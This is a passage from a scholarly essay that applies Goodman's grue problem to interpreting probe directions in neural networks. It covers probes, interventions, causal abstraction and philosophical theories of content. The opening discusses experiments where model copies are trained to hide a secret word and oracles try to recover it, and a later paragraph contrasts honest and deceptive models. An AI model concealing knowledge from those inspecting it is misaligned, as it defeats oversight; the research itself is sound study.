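They then trained oracles on activations from the original model or from one of the copies, and asked each oracle for the secret word. The table shows the results for copies that gave hints and had extra training only on the word game. A second language model judged whether each answer was close enough to count.

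| What the oracle was trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on the copies that refused to help, and the differences between the oracles were smaller, but training on the same word still gave no reliable advantage.

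Linear probes could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to report it, and Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the oracle's middle and later layers, where it turns the information into an answer. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a word that underlies every training example because the word doesn't help it answer any particular question. In any case, an oracle's failure to mention a property is weak evidence that the activation doesn't carry it.

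Bersia and Gaintseva also consider a rival reading of their own probes. The probes identified the secret word from a copy's activations almost perfectly, even when the copy was producing text on an unrelated topic. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting which copy the activations came from, without detecting anything about leaves or moons. Separating the two readings would require testing the probe on a newly trained copy with the same secret word.

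### Whose use should count?

Goodman counted how often a community of speakers had projected a predicate. For a direction in a network, we might instead count how often the network used the corresponding distinction during training. When applying a distinction to a new example improved the network's prediction, training tended to preserve that distinction. This is at least loosely like a community that keeps projecting the predicates that have worked.

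If human use determines entrenchment, we prefer "red" to the day-night rival for every direction that fits both, whatever the network is like. This is a sensible way to decide what to test first, and it gives us labels that people can understand. But as a prediction about a particular network at night, it is only as reliable as the assumption that the network groups things as we do.

The network's own history is usually better evidence. Suppose a researcher has labels for 1,000 day pictures, but the network trained on ten million pictures, a million of them taken at night. Applying the direction to those night pictures shows how it responds to colour at night, which the labelled sample doesn't cover. If red things score high there too, the network has a record of treating them alike by day and at night. But if the network also trained only on day pictures, its history fits both readings,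 and Dorst's objection applies to it as much as to a speaker. This kind of count has another difficulty, because the oracles show that a property can be present in every training example without the network ever learning to use it in its answers.

The two ways of counting differ most when a direction has no human word. One example is the imperceptible feature that helps a network recognise pandas. On ordinary pictures, "detects pandas" fits this feature as well as any new word would, so the familiar label is preferred if human use counts. An altered picture that people still recognise as a panda, but that no longer has the feature, is then a counterexample to that label. The remaining candidates may all be new predicates that nobody has projected. Unless one of them inherits entrenchment from a familiar parent, such as "texture", none overrides the others, and we can't project any of them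 under Goodman's rules.

If the network's use counts, the feature is already well entrenched, but people still can't say what it is. A language model might be able to describe it. Natural language autoencoders, a recent approach, pair a model that turns activations into text with another that turns the text back into activations. If such a pair were rewarded only for accurate reconstruction, it could use our words in private senses. It could write "green" for whatever helped the second model rebuild the activation, much as a grue-speaker might use the same sounds as we do for different classes. To check for this, we would have to ask someone outside the pair to apply the description to new inputs, and that person would rely on ordinary human usage.

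People can coin a word for the feature, but it would start with no record of past projections, as "electron" once did. It could gain one only if researchers learned to tell which pictures it applies to without running a network.

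## Tests of what the network does with a direction

Experiments can provide evidence about a direction, in addition to its past use by people or by a network. For probes, Frank Jackson's condition about how the examined things would have turned out in other circumstances suggests two experiments. One changes the light in a picture and keeps the colour the same. The other changes the activation and observes the network's output.

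### What would have happened otherwise

*Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue* (Schramm, 2014) illustrates Jackson's condition with diamonds. Suppose every diamond we have examined glints, but someone has polished them all. They wouldn't have glinted without the polishing, so they give us no reason to expect unpolished diamonds to glint. The condition blocks "grue" in the same way, because a green emerald wouldn't have been grue if nobody had examined it.

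Jackson's condition blocks an induction only when we *know* that the property depends on something like the polishing or the examination. *Counterfactuals and Grue* contrasts this with Peter Godfrey-Smith's approach in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), where a real dependence matters even if we don't know about it. Suppose a direction responds to red only in daylight, but nobody has checked. Jackson's condition then doesn't stop a researcher from projecting "detects red". On Godfrey-Smith's approach the induction is bad, and the researcher needs an experiment to find that out.

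We also have to ask about both properties in the hypothesis. Suppose a direction follows the day-night rival, and a researcher wants to project "every high-scoring picture shows something red". The tomato would still have been red if someone had photographed it at night, so the hypothesis seems to pass, although it's false. But the night photograph wouldn't have scored high. Goodman's emeroses raise the same problem, because a green emerald would still have been green if examined later, but it wouldn't have been an emerose. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to cover both properties, so for a probe we ask whether the picture would still have shown something red *and* still have scored high.

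Schramm objects that Jackson never explains why these claims about other circumstances should matter. On Schramm's view, they are part of the evidence. When we accept that an emerald is green, we also accept that it would have been green if nobody had looked. To use the emerald as evidence for "grue", we would have to accept that it would not have been green if nobody had looked, so we cannot consistently use the same emerald as evidence for both hypotheses.

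In Schramm's story, a paint factory accidentally makes green paint that will turn blue after ten years, and sells it as "guaranteed grue". The narrator's neighbour buys a canister, but the narrator suspects that it contains ordinary green paint. They agree about how the paint looks today and what the words mean, but disagree about what is in the canister. Researchers who disagree about whether a direction follows red or the day-night rival are in much the same position, except that they don't have to wait ten years to find out.

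Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that any way of knowing what an unexamined emerald would have been like begs the question against someone who prefers "grue". *Counterfactuals and Grue* replies that we know it from our general theory of the physical world, which we accept because it explains so much else. This reply seems right for emeralds, but we have no such theory of a newly found direction.

### Changing the light and keeping the colour

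The obvious experiment is to photograph the same car from the same spot by day and at night, and compare the scores. Ordinary night photographs are less useful because they differ from day photographs in other ways, such as having more streets and headlights and fewer gardens. If red things scored lower in them, we wouldn't know whether the darkness or the streets caused the drop.

We could also darken a day photograph on a computer, which keeps every object in place. But the edited photograph would lack the grain and coloured lamplight of a real night photograph, and a network might respond to traces of the editing. If the real pair and the edited pair give the same result, that result is unlikely to be caused by something present in only one of the pairs.

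A thorough experimenter would photograph a red car and a green car, each by day and at night, and would get the same four scores whether they described colours in our terms or a grue-speaker's. This would answer a grue-speaker who objected that our pair changes the colour along with the light.

These scores tell us what the direction follows. They don't tell us whether the network does anything with it.

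### Removing, steering and swapping

Researchers use three main interventions to test what a network does with a probe direction. Below, **h** is an activation and **d** is the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The examples use **h** = (3, 1) and **d** = (1, 0).

| Intervention | New activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | **h** − (**h** · **d**) **d** | (0, 1) |
| Steering by an amount α | **h** + α**d** | (5, 1) if α is 2 |
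| Swapping in the value from a donor **h′** | **h** + (**h′** · **d** − **h** · **d**) **d** | (−2, 1) if the donor is (−2, 4) |

Removal erases the activation's component along the direction. Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction to the activation. Swapping replaces the component along the direction with the one from another input's activation, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

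Two hypothetical networks show which rivals these tests can exclude. Both write correct captions for all our day and night pictures. The *plain* network stores colour *c* along the direction and writes "red" when the score is positive. The *switching* network stores the day-night rival, −*c*·*l*, along the direction and the light *l* somewhere else. Its later layers multiply the two and reverse the sign, which recovers the colour because −(−*c*·*l*)·*l* = *c*.

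The two networks give the same scores on all day pictures and the same captions on all pictures. Here is what they write after an intervention:

| Intervention | Plain network | Switching network |
|---|---|---|
| Lime by day, value from a tomato by day | red | red |
| Lime at night, value from a tomato at night | red | red |
| Lime at night, value from a tomato by day | red | green |
| Fire engine at night, value from a tomato by day | red | green |
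| Any picture, direction removed | no colour | no colour |

Suppose the score of the lime at night is replaced with the score of the tomato by day. In the plain network, this changes the lime's score from −1 to 1, so the caption changes to "red". In the switching network, both already score 1, so the swap changes nothing and the caption stays "green".

Swaps between two pictures taken in the same light can't distinguish the networks, even if both were taken at night. The tomato at night scores −1 in the switching network. If we give this value to the lime at night, the later layers compute −(−1)·1 = 1 and output "red", just as the plain network does. If every donor came from the same light as its recipient, a researcher could run thousands of successful swaps without learning anything about the day-night rival.

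Steering also distinguishes the networks, because raising the score turns night captions "red" in the plain network and "green" in the switching one. It can also show when one of the simpler rival interpretations is right, as long as we read the whole caption. If the direction is a mixture of colour and light, like "red or night", steering a lime by day may produce a caption about a red object in the dark. If the direction represents shininess, the caption may describe a shiny lime. But a large push can produce activations that no picture would, and we may learn little about the network's normal operation from its response to them.

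Removing a direction tests whether it matters at all. It doesn't distinguish the plain network from the switching one, because both lose the colour. A negative result can also mislead, because a network may have several ways to produce the same behaviour, as *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) stresses. If a second direction also carries colour, the captions may stay correct after we remove the first, even though the network normally uses both.

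### Readable properties that don't matter much

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words, and measured how this affected its predictions. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it. This result challenged the then-common practice of treating a good probe score as evidence that a network uses a property.

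Removing a single direction often isn't enough for such an experiment, because a new probe can find the same property along another direction. Researchers therefore train a probe, remove its direction, train another, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. This can also remove a lot of other information, so a fair comparison is to remove the same number of random directions.

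The result is consistent with the ridge-regression study, where the most accurate probes used directions that had almost no effect on the output. But amnesic probing is as ambiguous as the labels it uses. If we fit the probes on day pictures, we remove whatever matches "red" by day. In the switching network, we would remove the day-night rival, and the captions would get worse just as they would in the plain network.

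### A swap that works by the wrong route

A successful swap of values along a direction, or within a larger subspace, can seem like strong evidence that a network both stores and uses a property there, even when it does not. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this happens.

In an invented example, two numbers in an activation, *x* and *y*, matter for the direction. *x* is 1 for red things and −1 for green things, but later layers don't use it. *y* is 0 for every ordinary picture, but changing it would affect later layers. The network computes the colour separately, as a number *q* that is also 1 for red and −1 for green, and outputs "red" if *q* + 2*y* is positive.

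Suppose our direction points equally along *x* and *y*. It separates red from green perfectly, because *x* does. The tomato's two numbers are (1, 0) and the lime's are (−1, 0). When we give the lime the tomato's value along this direction, its numbers become (0, 1). The total is now −1 + 2 = 1, and the network outputs "red".

The swap worked, but the network never uses this direction to name a colour. The direction has two parts, *x* and *y*. The colour is carried by *x*, which has no effect on the caption. The caption does respond to *y*, but *y* carries no information until we interfere. Swapping the two parts separately shows this. Changing *x* from −1 to 1 leaves the caption "green", and swapping *y* changes nothing because it is 0 in both pictures.

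Researchers disagree about how damaging such cases are. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite counterarguments to some of these criticisms. In any case, a successful swap does not by itself show that the network ordinarily uses that pathway.

### Tracing what feeds a probe

We can also trace a direction's causes rather than its effects. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

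Palit and colleagues adapted an existing method for explaining why a language model predicts a particular next word. The method replaces the main non-linear part of each layer with a *transcoder*, which approximates that part's output as a sum of a few features. Researchers can then trace each feature's contribution through the model to the score for the next word, producing a graph of features and their influences. Palit and colleagues instead traced contributions to the probe's score.

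A graph for one target may not explain the other. For example, given a harassment report that quotes an abusive message, a model might predict the harmless next word "removed". A graph for that word needn't show how the model detected the abuse.

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe's score and one for the next word. They then switched off the features that appeared in only one of the graphs:

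| Model and probe | Normal probe score | Score without probe-only features | Next word changed | Score without word-only features | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% | 101.82 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% | 41.84 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

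For toxicity, the separation is clean in both models. This results partly from how the method selects features, since it picks them for their influence on one target and leaves out those that also influence the other. The graphs could still have been inaccurate about these influences, but they were accurate for toxicity.

Truthfulness gave weaker results. In Gemma, the probe's score depended mostly on features that both graphs shared. Switching those off reduced the score from 41.87 to 2.93 and changed the next word in 67 per cent of cases. In Llama, switching off the probe-only features did not change the score, so the graph had not identified features that affected it.

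Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's held-out accuracy from the shape of its graph. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. This may help researchers find good layers to probe. But held-out accuracy can't distinguish between rival interpretations that agree on the held-out set, so a prediction of that accuracy can't either.

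In the colour example, tracing would be useful if we compared day and night pictures. If features for tomatoes and fire engines raised the score by day, but features for grass and limes raised it at night, that would be good evidence for the day-night rival and would suggest where to look for the reversal. But this evidence would depend on our names for the features, which are content hypotheses that face the same problem.

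The toxicity result also shows a limit of output tests. If we had looked only at the next word, we might have concluded that the model ignores toxicity, even though it may use toxicity for a later word or a different kind of prompt.

### "Used as red" has rivals too

The main objection to these tests is that we can run only finitely many of them. Suppose we swap values along a direction in 10,000 cases, by day and by night but never under sodium street lamps, and the captions always change as they would if the network used the direction as red. These results also fit the hypothesis that the network uses the direction as red except under those lamps, where it uses it as green. The tests were meant to help us choose between interpretations of the direction, but they leave the same problem for interpreting how the network uses it.

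Running more swaps on the same collection doesn't remove the difficulty. From 1,000 pictures we can form 999,000 pairs of a picture and a different donor, and we can learn a good deal about all of them from a random sample. But if none of the 1,000 pictures shows a sodium lamp, the swaps don't test what the network does with a picture that does.

We have a reply that Goodman's gemmologist lacked, because we can test what the network does with a direction. If a network uses a direction differently under sodium lamps, something in its later layers must combine the score with information about the lamp. We can look for this dependence without knowing exactly what form it takes. Removing the information about light ruins the switching network's colour captions, even for day pictures, because the later layers multiply the score by *l*. The plain network's captions still name the right colours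 after the same removal.

This test needs a direction for light, which we could find from pictures of grey walls by day and at night, without any night pictures of red things. One experiment would then count against many rivals that depend on that direction, including some whose exact rule nobody had thought of.

This reply is limited because we have to think of light as a possible condition before we can remove it, and the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere. The test also assumes that the light direction represents light. If it represented the presence of sky instead, we would have tested for the wrong dependence. The reply also does little about natural confounders, since a network that already represents what Alice thinks or what the instructions require can use that information.

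The objection is right that interventions don't prove "used as red" for every possible picture. But one swap between a day picture and a night picture distinguishes the plain network from the switching network, even though the two have the same day scores and the same captions.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

In these examples we always intervened along a straight direction. Sutter and colleagues show how much depends on that restriction.

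Their subject is *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a language model has to finish the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. If the network follows this algorithm, its activations should contain the algorithm's intermediate result, "first" or "second". When we swap the part of the activation that holds this result with the corresponding part from another sentence, the network should give the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which it does.

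Researchers first have to find the right part of the activation. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that one portion of it carries the intermediate result. They then swap this portion and apply the map in reverse. Usually the map is linear, like a rotation. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that a map with perfect accuracy then exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

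- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

Roughly, every input produces its own activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and look up what the algorithm would do. Every output also has some activation that leads to it, so the map can then supply one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Since that answer comes from the map, the map's success is not evidence of how the network normally gets its answers.

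The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers (the usual design for language models) whose weights are still random. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

Training can also find such maps. On the name task, Sutter and colleagues achieved near-perfect accuracy with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. These models don't even meet the fifth assumption. On a simpler task, judging whether pairs of inputs match, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent with a small random network. But an algorithm that just copied the first input stayed at about 50 per cent, probably because the map was still not powerful enough.

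We can construct the same effect with colours. The plain network stores colour *c* and light *l* along separate directions. We can replace *c* by *g* = −*c*·*l* and keep *l*, and this map is reversible because *c* = −*g*·*l*. If we swap values of *g* through this map, the plain network behaves exactly as if it first computed the day-night rival and then recovered the colour. The lime at night and the tomato by day both have *g* = 1, so swapping *g* changes nothing and the caption stays "green", as in the switching network. If we swap *c* directly, the plain network writes "red".

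Both algorithms fit the plain network perfectly, each through its own alignment map. Flexible alignment maps can therefore allow rival interpretations of the same interventions, much as a grue-like vocabulary allows rival descriptions of the same evidence. Allowing only rotations rules out the map to *g*, because no rotation multiplies *c* by *l*.

We have a reason to try linear maps first that comes from how the network computes, rather than just from our choice of words. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation's numbers, so what it can easily read depends on how the network arranges those numbers. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some properties in non-linear ways, and a search limited to straight directions could miss those. Linear maps may therefore be too restrictive, while unrestricted maps can find almost anything, a problem they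 call the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

They think that generalisation should help. The flexible maps passed ordinary held-out tests, where the names were familiar, but did badly when the training and test sentences contained different names. It is good practical advice to test a map on kinds of input that its training data didn't include.

In the largest of the four language models tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's performance, while the most flexible map was near-perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour linear representations here, but that they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the restriction on the maps case by case.

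### Which claims the evidence supports

Perhaps we should give up on "used as red" for all pictures and claim only what the tests support. Joshi and colleagues offer a guide, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Their own example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the levels apply to colour in the same way:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
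|---|---|---|
| **Observation:** the scores match the colours | We can read colour from this layer | The network uses this direction for colour |
| **Intervention:** swaps change the captions | Changing this direction changes colour captions, under the conditions tested | This is *the* way the network handles colour, or it works in new conditions |
| **Counterfactual:** a different value would have changed the caption for this very picture | A claim about this one picture | The same holds for other pictures |

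The last level is close to Jackson's question, which also concerns what would have happened to particular things. We can often answer such a question about an activation by running the same picture through the same network with one value changed, whereas we can't go back and photograph the same moment of a street scene at night. Joshi and colleagues are right that this shows only the effect of the intervention we ran on the picture we used. To extend the answer to other interventions or pictures, we need assumptions about how the network works.

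They also checked how often published claims go further than their evidence. They compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its method for 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The wording was stronger in 53.5 per cent of cases. Typically, researchers train a probe, which is observation, and then write that the model "encodes" a property, which can suggest much more. The figure fell to 47 per cent when they excused cases that rested only on conventional phrases.

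Language models did most of the labelling and agreed with one another only moderately, so these figures are rough. The study also measured how readers might interpret the wording, but many researchers probably use "encodes" to mean only "we can read it from here".

In 2025, Neel Nanda and others defended the pragmatic view that interpretability researchers should choose test tasks that resemble their real goal and judge methods by their results. One might conclude that the problems above don't matter if a method works. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out the possibility that the method would pass the test but fail at the goal. A probe that follows the day-night rival would do very well on a test task made of day pictures.

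They propose stating which hypotheses the evidence has not ruled out. They call a set of hypotheses that no available test can separate an *equivalence class*. For example, we can't tell whether an iron filing is magnetised by looking at it and weighing it, so the hypotheses that it is and that it isn't belong to the same class until we can test it with a magnet. Likewise, if a text's topic and sentiment always change together in the data, we can't tell from the data which of them a direction tracks.

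This is Goodman's problem in statistical terms, and it suggests what to vary next. "Red" and "red except under sodium lamps" stay in the same class until someone tests under a sodium lamp or finds out whether the later layers use information about the lamp.

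## Whether a direction has one correct content

When no available test separates two readings of a direction, one of them may still be correct, just as Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs when he died, though nobody will ever know it. It's also possible that nothing about the network makes either reading correct. Hamlet, for example, has no definite number of hairs, because Shakespeare never gave him one.

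The model's weights determine how a red car under a sodium lamp would score on a direction, whether or not anyone photographs one. So there is a fact about whether "red" or "red except under sodium lamps" better describes the direction's scores. But "detects red" often also implies that some scores can be mistakes. Suppose an orange car at dusk gets a high score. We could say that the direction detects red and the score is a mistake, or that it detects "red or orange at dusk" and the score is correct. Both descriptions fit every score the direction will ever give, and even someone who had run every possible picture would still have to decide which scores were mistakes.

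Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, here the direction, from its *content*, or what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. A theory of content has to explain why a vehicle has one content rather than another.

### The disjunction problem

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this leaves no room for error. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. The fox caused the thought, so the thought must represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. The cause of every other apparent mistake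 becomes part of the content in the same way.

One remedy is to say that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two of Fodor's objections to this. If only dogs cause a state in good light, the state could represent either dogs or dogs in good light. And even if it represents dogs when the light is good, it might represent something else when the light is bad.

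The day-night rival is of the latter kind. If daylight is the normal condition, a direction that follows colour by day represents red by day, but it could represent green at night. We can call its high score for a lime at night a mistake only if we have a reason to think it also represents red at night.

### Dretske: what training selected

Fred Dretske's account of representation starts from *indication*. Smoke indicates fire if, given the smoke and the right background conditions, there is certain to be a fire. Indication can't be mistaken, so to allow for misrepresentation, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left even when it's stuck. Brain states can acquire such functions through natural selection or learning, and directions in a network might acquire them through training.

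Dretske saw a problem with this, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free mud they need. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they misrepresent where it is. But if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they indicate it correctly. In the past the magnets did both, and both helped the bacteria survive.

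A network that trained only on day pictures is in much the same position. In every training picture, "red" and the day-night rival were both true or both false. A direction that indicated one also indicated the other, so we can't tell from its usefulness in training which of the two it has the function of indicating. If the training data had included night pictures, a direction that followed the rival would have led to wrong captions unless later layers corrected for it. On Dretske's theory, more varied training data can therefore make a direction's content more definite.

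In an earlier version of the theory, from 1981, a learning period fixes a state's content, and anything outside that content that triggers the state later is an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He added that a fox seen just before the end would have triggered the "dog" state too, so the learner may have learned "dog or fox" all along. Training does have a clear end in a network with frozen weights, but Fodor's second objection still applies. A lime photographed at night would have scored high if the network had been shown it on the last day of training.

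If we reply that training would have corrected this score, we are relying on the caption that someone would have given the picture, and so on what that person meant by "red". Fodor thought that relying on a teacher's intentions defeats the purpose of a theory meant to explain where meaning comes from.

People's intentions can determine what a machine's states represent, but they rarely do so for a particular direction in a network. We can use a column of mercury to measure temperature or air pressure, and it represents whichever we use it to measure. Engineers have intentions about the captions a network produces, but rarely about a particular direction in one of its layers.

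### Millikan: what later layers need

Ruth Millikan puts more weight on the *consumers* of a representation, the systems that respond to it. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response would help them survive, so the calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes.

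The later layers of a captioning network are the consumers of a direction in an earlier layer. In the plain network, they output "red" whenever the score is high. This caption is correct only if the picture shows something red, by day or at night, so the direction represents red. In the switching network, the later layers reverse the score at night. Their captions are correct only if the score is high for red things by day and non-red things at night, so the direction represents the day-night rival.

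The theory also allows for a direction that is regularly wrong. A *careless* network might have a direction that follows the day-night rival and later layers that write "red" for every high score. Its captions would be right by day and wrong at night. If the later layers have the function of naming colours correctly, the direction represents red and misrepresents limes at night.

But suppose the careless network trained only on day pictures. For Millikan, content depends on the past occasions that explain why the consumers are there, and daylight was present on all of them. One might conclude that the direction represents "red in daylight". Philosophers have discussed a similar worry about frogs. A frog needs oxygen to catch a fly, but the state that makes it snap doesn't seem to represent oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that a condition belongs to the content only if it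 is specific to the state. Oxygen is there whether or not the frog sees a fly, so it doesn't count. Daylight doesn't count either, because it was there whether the score was high or low.

This reply excludes "red in daylight" but not the day-night rival, which was true in training exactly when the score was high. The training history doesn't settle what the direction represents at night, because neither red nor green things at night contributed to the later layers' success. So we can't exclude the rival by saying that those layers succeeded because things were red and that the "green at night" half played no part.

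Millikan's theory also gives surprising results. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look for something red, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, since that is what made it useful, and Millikan accepts this. On Karen Neander's theory, it represents red, because a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system was selected for responding to, and the kimu's eyes never responded to snorf.

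A similar disagreement can arise about a network that picks out ripe tomatoes by their colour. Suppose it gives a low score to a ripe tomato of a green variety. The score is a mistake if the direction represents ripeness, as it would for Millikan, but correct if the direction represents red, as it would for Neander. The two theories agree about every score and every training picture, so no experiment on the network would show which is right.

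### Fodor: mistakes that depend on successes

Fodor's own theory doesn't use history at all. Foxes sometimes make us think of dogs, but only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, whereas dogs would still have it if foxes didn't. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. For a direction, the theory says that a high score represents red if:

- it is a law that red things cause a high score,
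- anything else that causes a high score does so only because red things do, and not the other way round, and
- this dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of one cause having led to the other in the past.

This works well for "red or orange at dusk". An orange car at dusk scores high because it looks red in that light. If red things no longer raised the score, the orange car wouldn't raise it either. But if orange things stopped looking red at dusk, red things would still score high. The direction therefore represents red, and the orange car's score is a mistake.

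Fodor's theory does worse with a direction that carries the day-night rival. Red things by day and green things at night raise the score through the same multiplication of colour and light. Disabling the multiplication removes both effects, so neither depends on the other in the way Fodor requires. Philosophers have raised the same problem about jade, which is two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart. On Fodor's theory, a thought that either mineral would trigger can't represent just one of them. It can't represent jade in general either, because if any of the laws involved failed, the others would too. By the same reasoning, the direction wouldn't represent the day-night rival, although that is the obvious way to describe the direction.

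Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that electrodes could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs could. Similarly, steering can directly raise a direction's score in a network whether or not red things raise it. If we count steering as a cause, almost no direction satisfies Fodor's conditions. Fodor could restrict the theory to causes that act through the network's input, but he would then need to justify that restriction without already assuming which causes matter.

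### Same weights, different histories

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person, with no past of its own. If history fixes content, as Millikan holds, Swampman's thoughts have no content at first, even though it behaves just like the original.

Networks can raise the same problem. Suppose two companies end up with identical weights, one after training on day pictures only and the other after training on day and night pictures. This would be an extraordinary coincidence, but it's possible. The two networks would give the same score and the same caption for every picture, yet their directions might represent different things. A researcher who downloaded the weights without knowing how the company trained them could predict every score by running the network, but couldn't find out what the direction represents by studying it.

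A theory based only on the network's internal structure would avoid this. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the relations among internal states may fix their content without an outside interpreter. Such relations can distinguish red from the day-night rival. A tomato at night lies close to a tomato by day along a direction that follows colour, but close to a lime by day along one that follows the rival. However, if we exchange red and green everywhere, the pattern of distances stays the same. We therefore can't tell from structure alone which colour a high score represents, at least when there are only two colours.

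### Conditions written for language models

Some philosophers have proposed conditions for representation that researchers can test on language models. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) holds that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, but it represents only the streets to someone who uses it to find their way.

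Information alone is a weak condition. Yetman measures it as *mutual information*, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a direction follows the day-night rival, and there are equal numbers of red and green pictures in each setting. By day, the sign of the score carries 1 bit about colour, the maximum. At night every answer is the wrong way round, but the sign still carries 1 bit because anyone who knew this could reverse the answers. In an even mixture of day and night pictures, it carries 0 bits. The result depends on the sample, and even the maximum doesn't establish whether a high score means red or green.

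Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for when a probe has found a representation of some property:

- **Information.** The activations that the probe picks out carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses them in the right way to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** They could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The use condition excludes by-products, such as an exclusive-or that no later layer uses. The misrepresentation condition excludes the trivial reading on which a direction represents "whatever scores high", because on that reading no score could be wrong.

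Testing whether a model uses a property is fairly easy when the property is grammatical. After the word "People", the model should predict "are". If we edit the activation from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Harding also argued that the repeated removal used in amnesic probing doesn't distinguish the intended content from a confounder, just as removal couldn't distinguish the plain network from the switching one.

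### Four standards for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a direction for truth counts as representing a model's beliefs. They propose four standards, each of which excludes different rivals:

| Standard | What it requires | A rival it excludes | A rival that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right answers where the model should know them | The opinions of someone who is often wrong | "True and easy to check online" |
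| Coherence | Consistent answers for rewordings and logical combinations | The product of truth and negation | What is true in a consistent story |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading off truth in every subject | "True about geography, false about anything else" | What scientists accept |
| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief | A by-product that later layers ignore | What most people believe |

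Accuracy is the easiest standard to check, but we can check it only on questions whose answers we know. On those questions, "true" and "true and easy to check online" may always apply to the same statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found a more ordinary failure, in which a published probe's accuracy fell from more than 80 per cent on common facts to between 40 and 60 per cent once the data included negated statements.

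We can test whether a direction is coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent direction shouldn't mark it as both even and odd. This test excludes the product of truth and negation, which stays the same when we negate a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein say that "true and easy to check online" can pass. Strictly, it should fail, because if a true statement is hard to check, neither it nor its negation has this property. But a test made of well-known facts would never include such a statement.

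Uniformity comes closest to excluding grue-like rivals. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly treat a direction whose meaning flips with the subject as encoding truth in more than one way. But Goodman's symmetry applies here too. A direction that follows the day-night rival encodes the rival in the same way throughout, even though it encodes colour in two ways, one for each kind of light. So uniformity excludes the rival only if we have already decided to ask about colour.

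To test for use, we can tell a model that it's raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we move its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should give worse advice. This is harder than testing grammar, because we need to know what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently. A model that predicts what people write would also benefit from representing what most people believe, so this standard also fails to rule out some rival interpretations.

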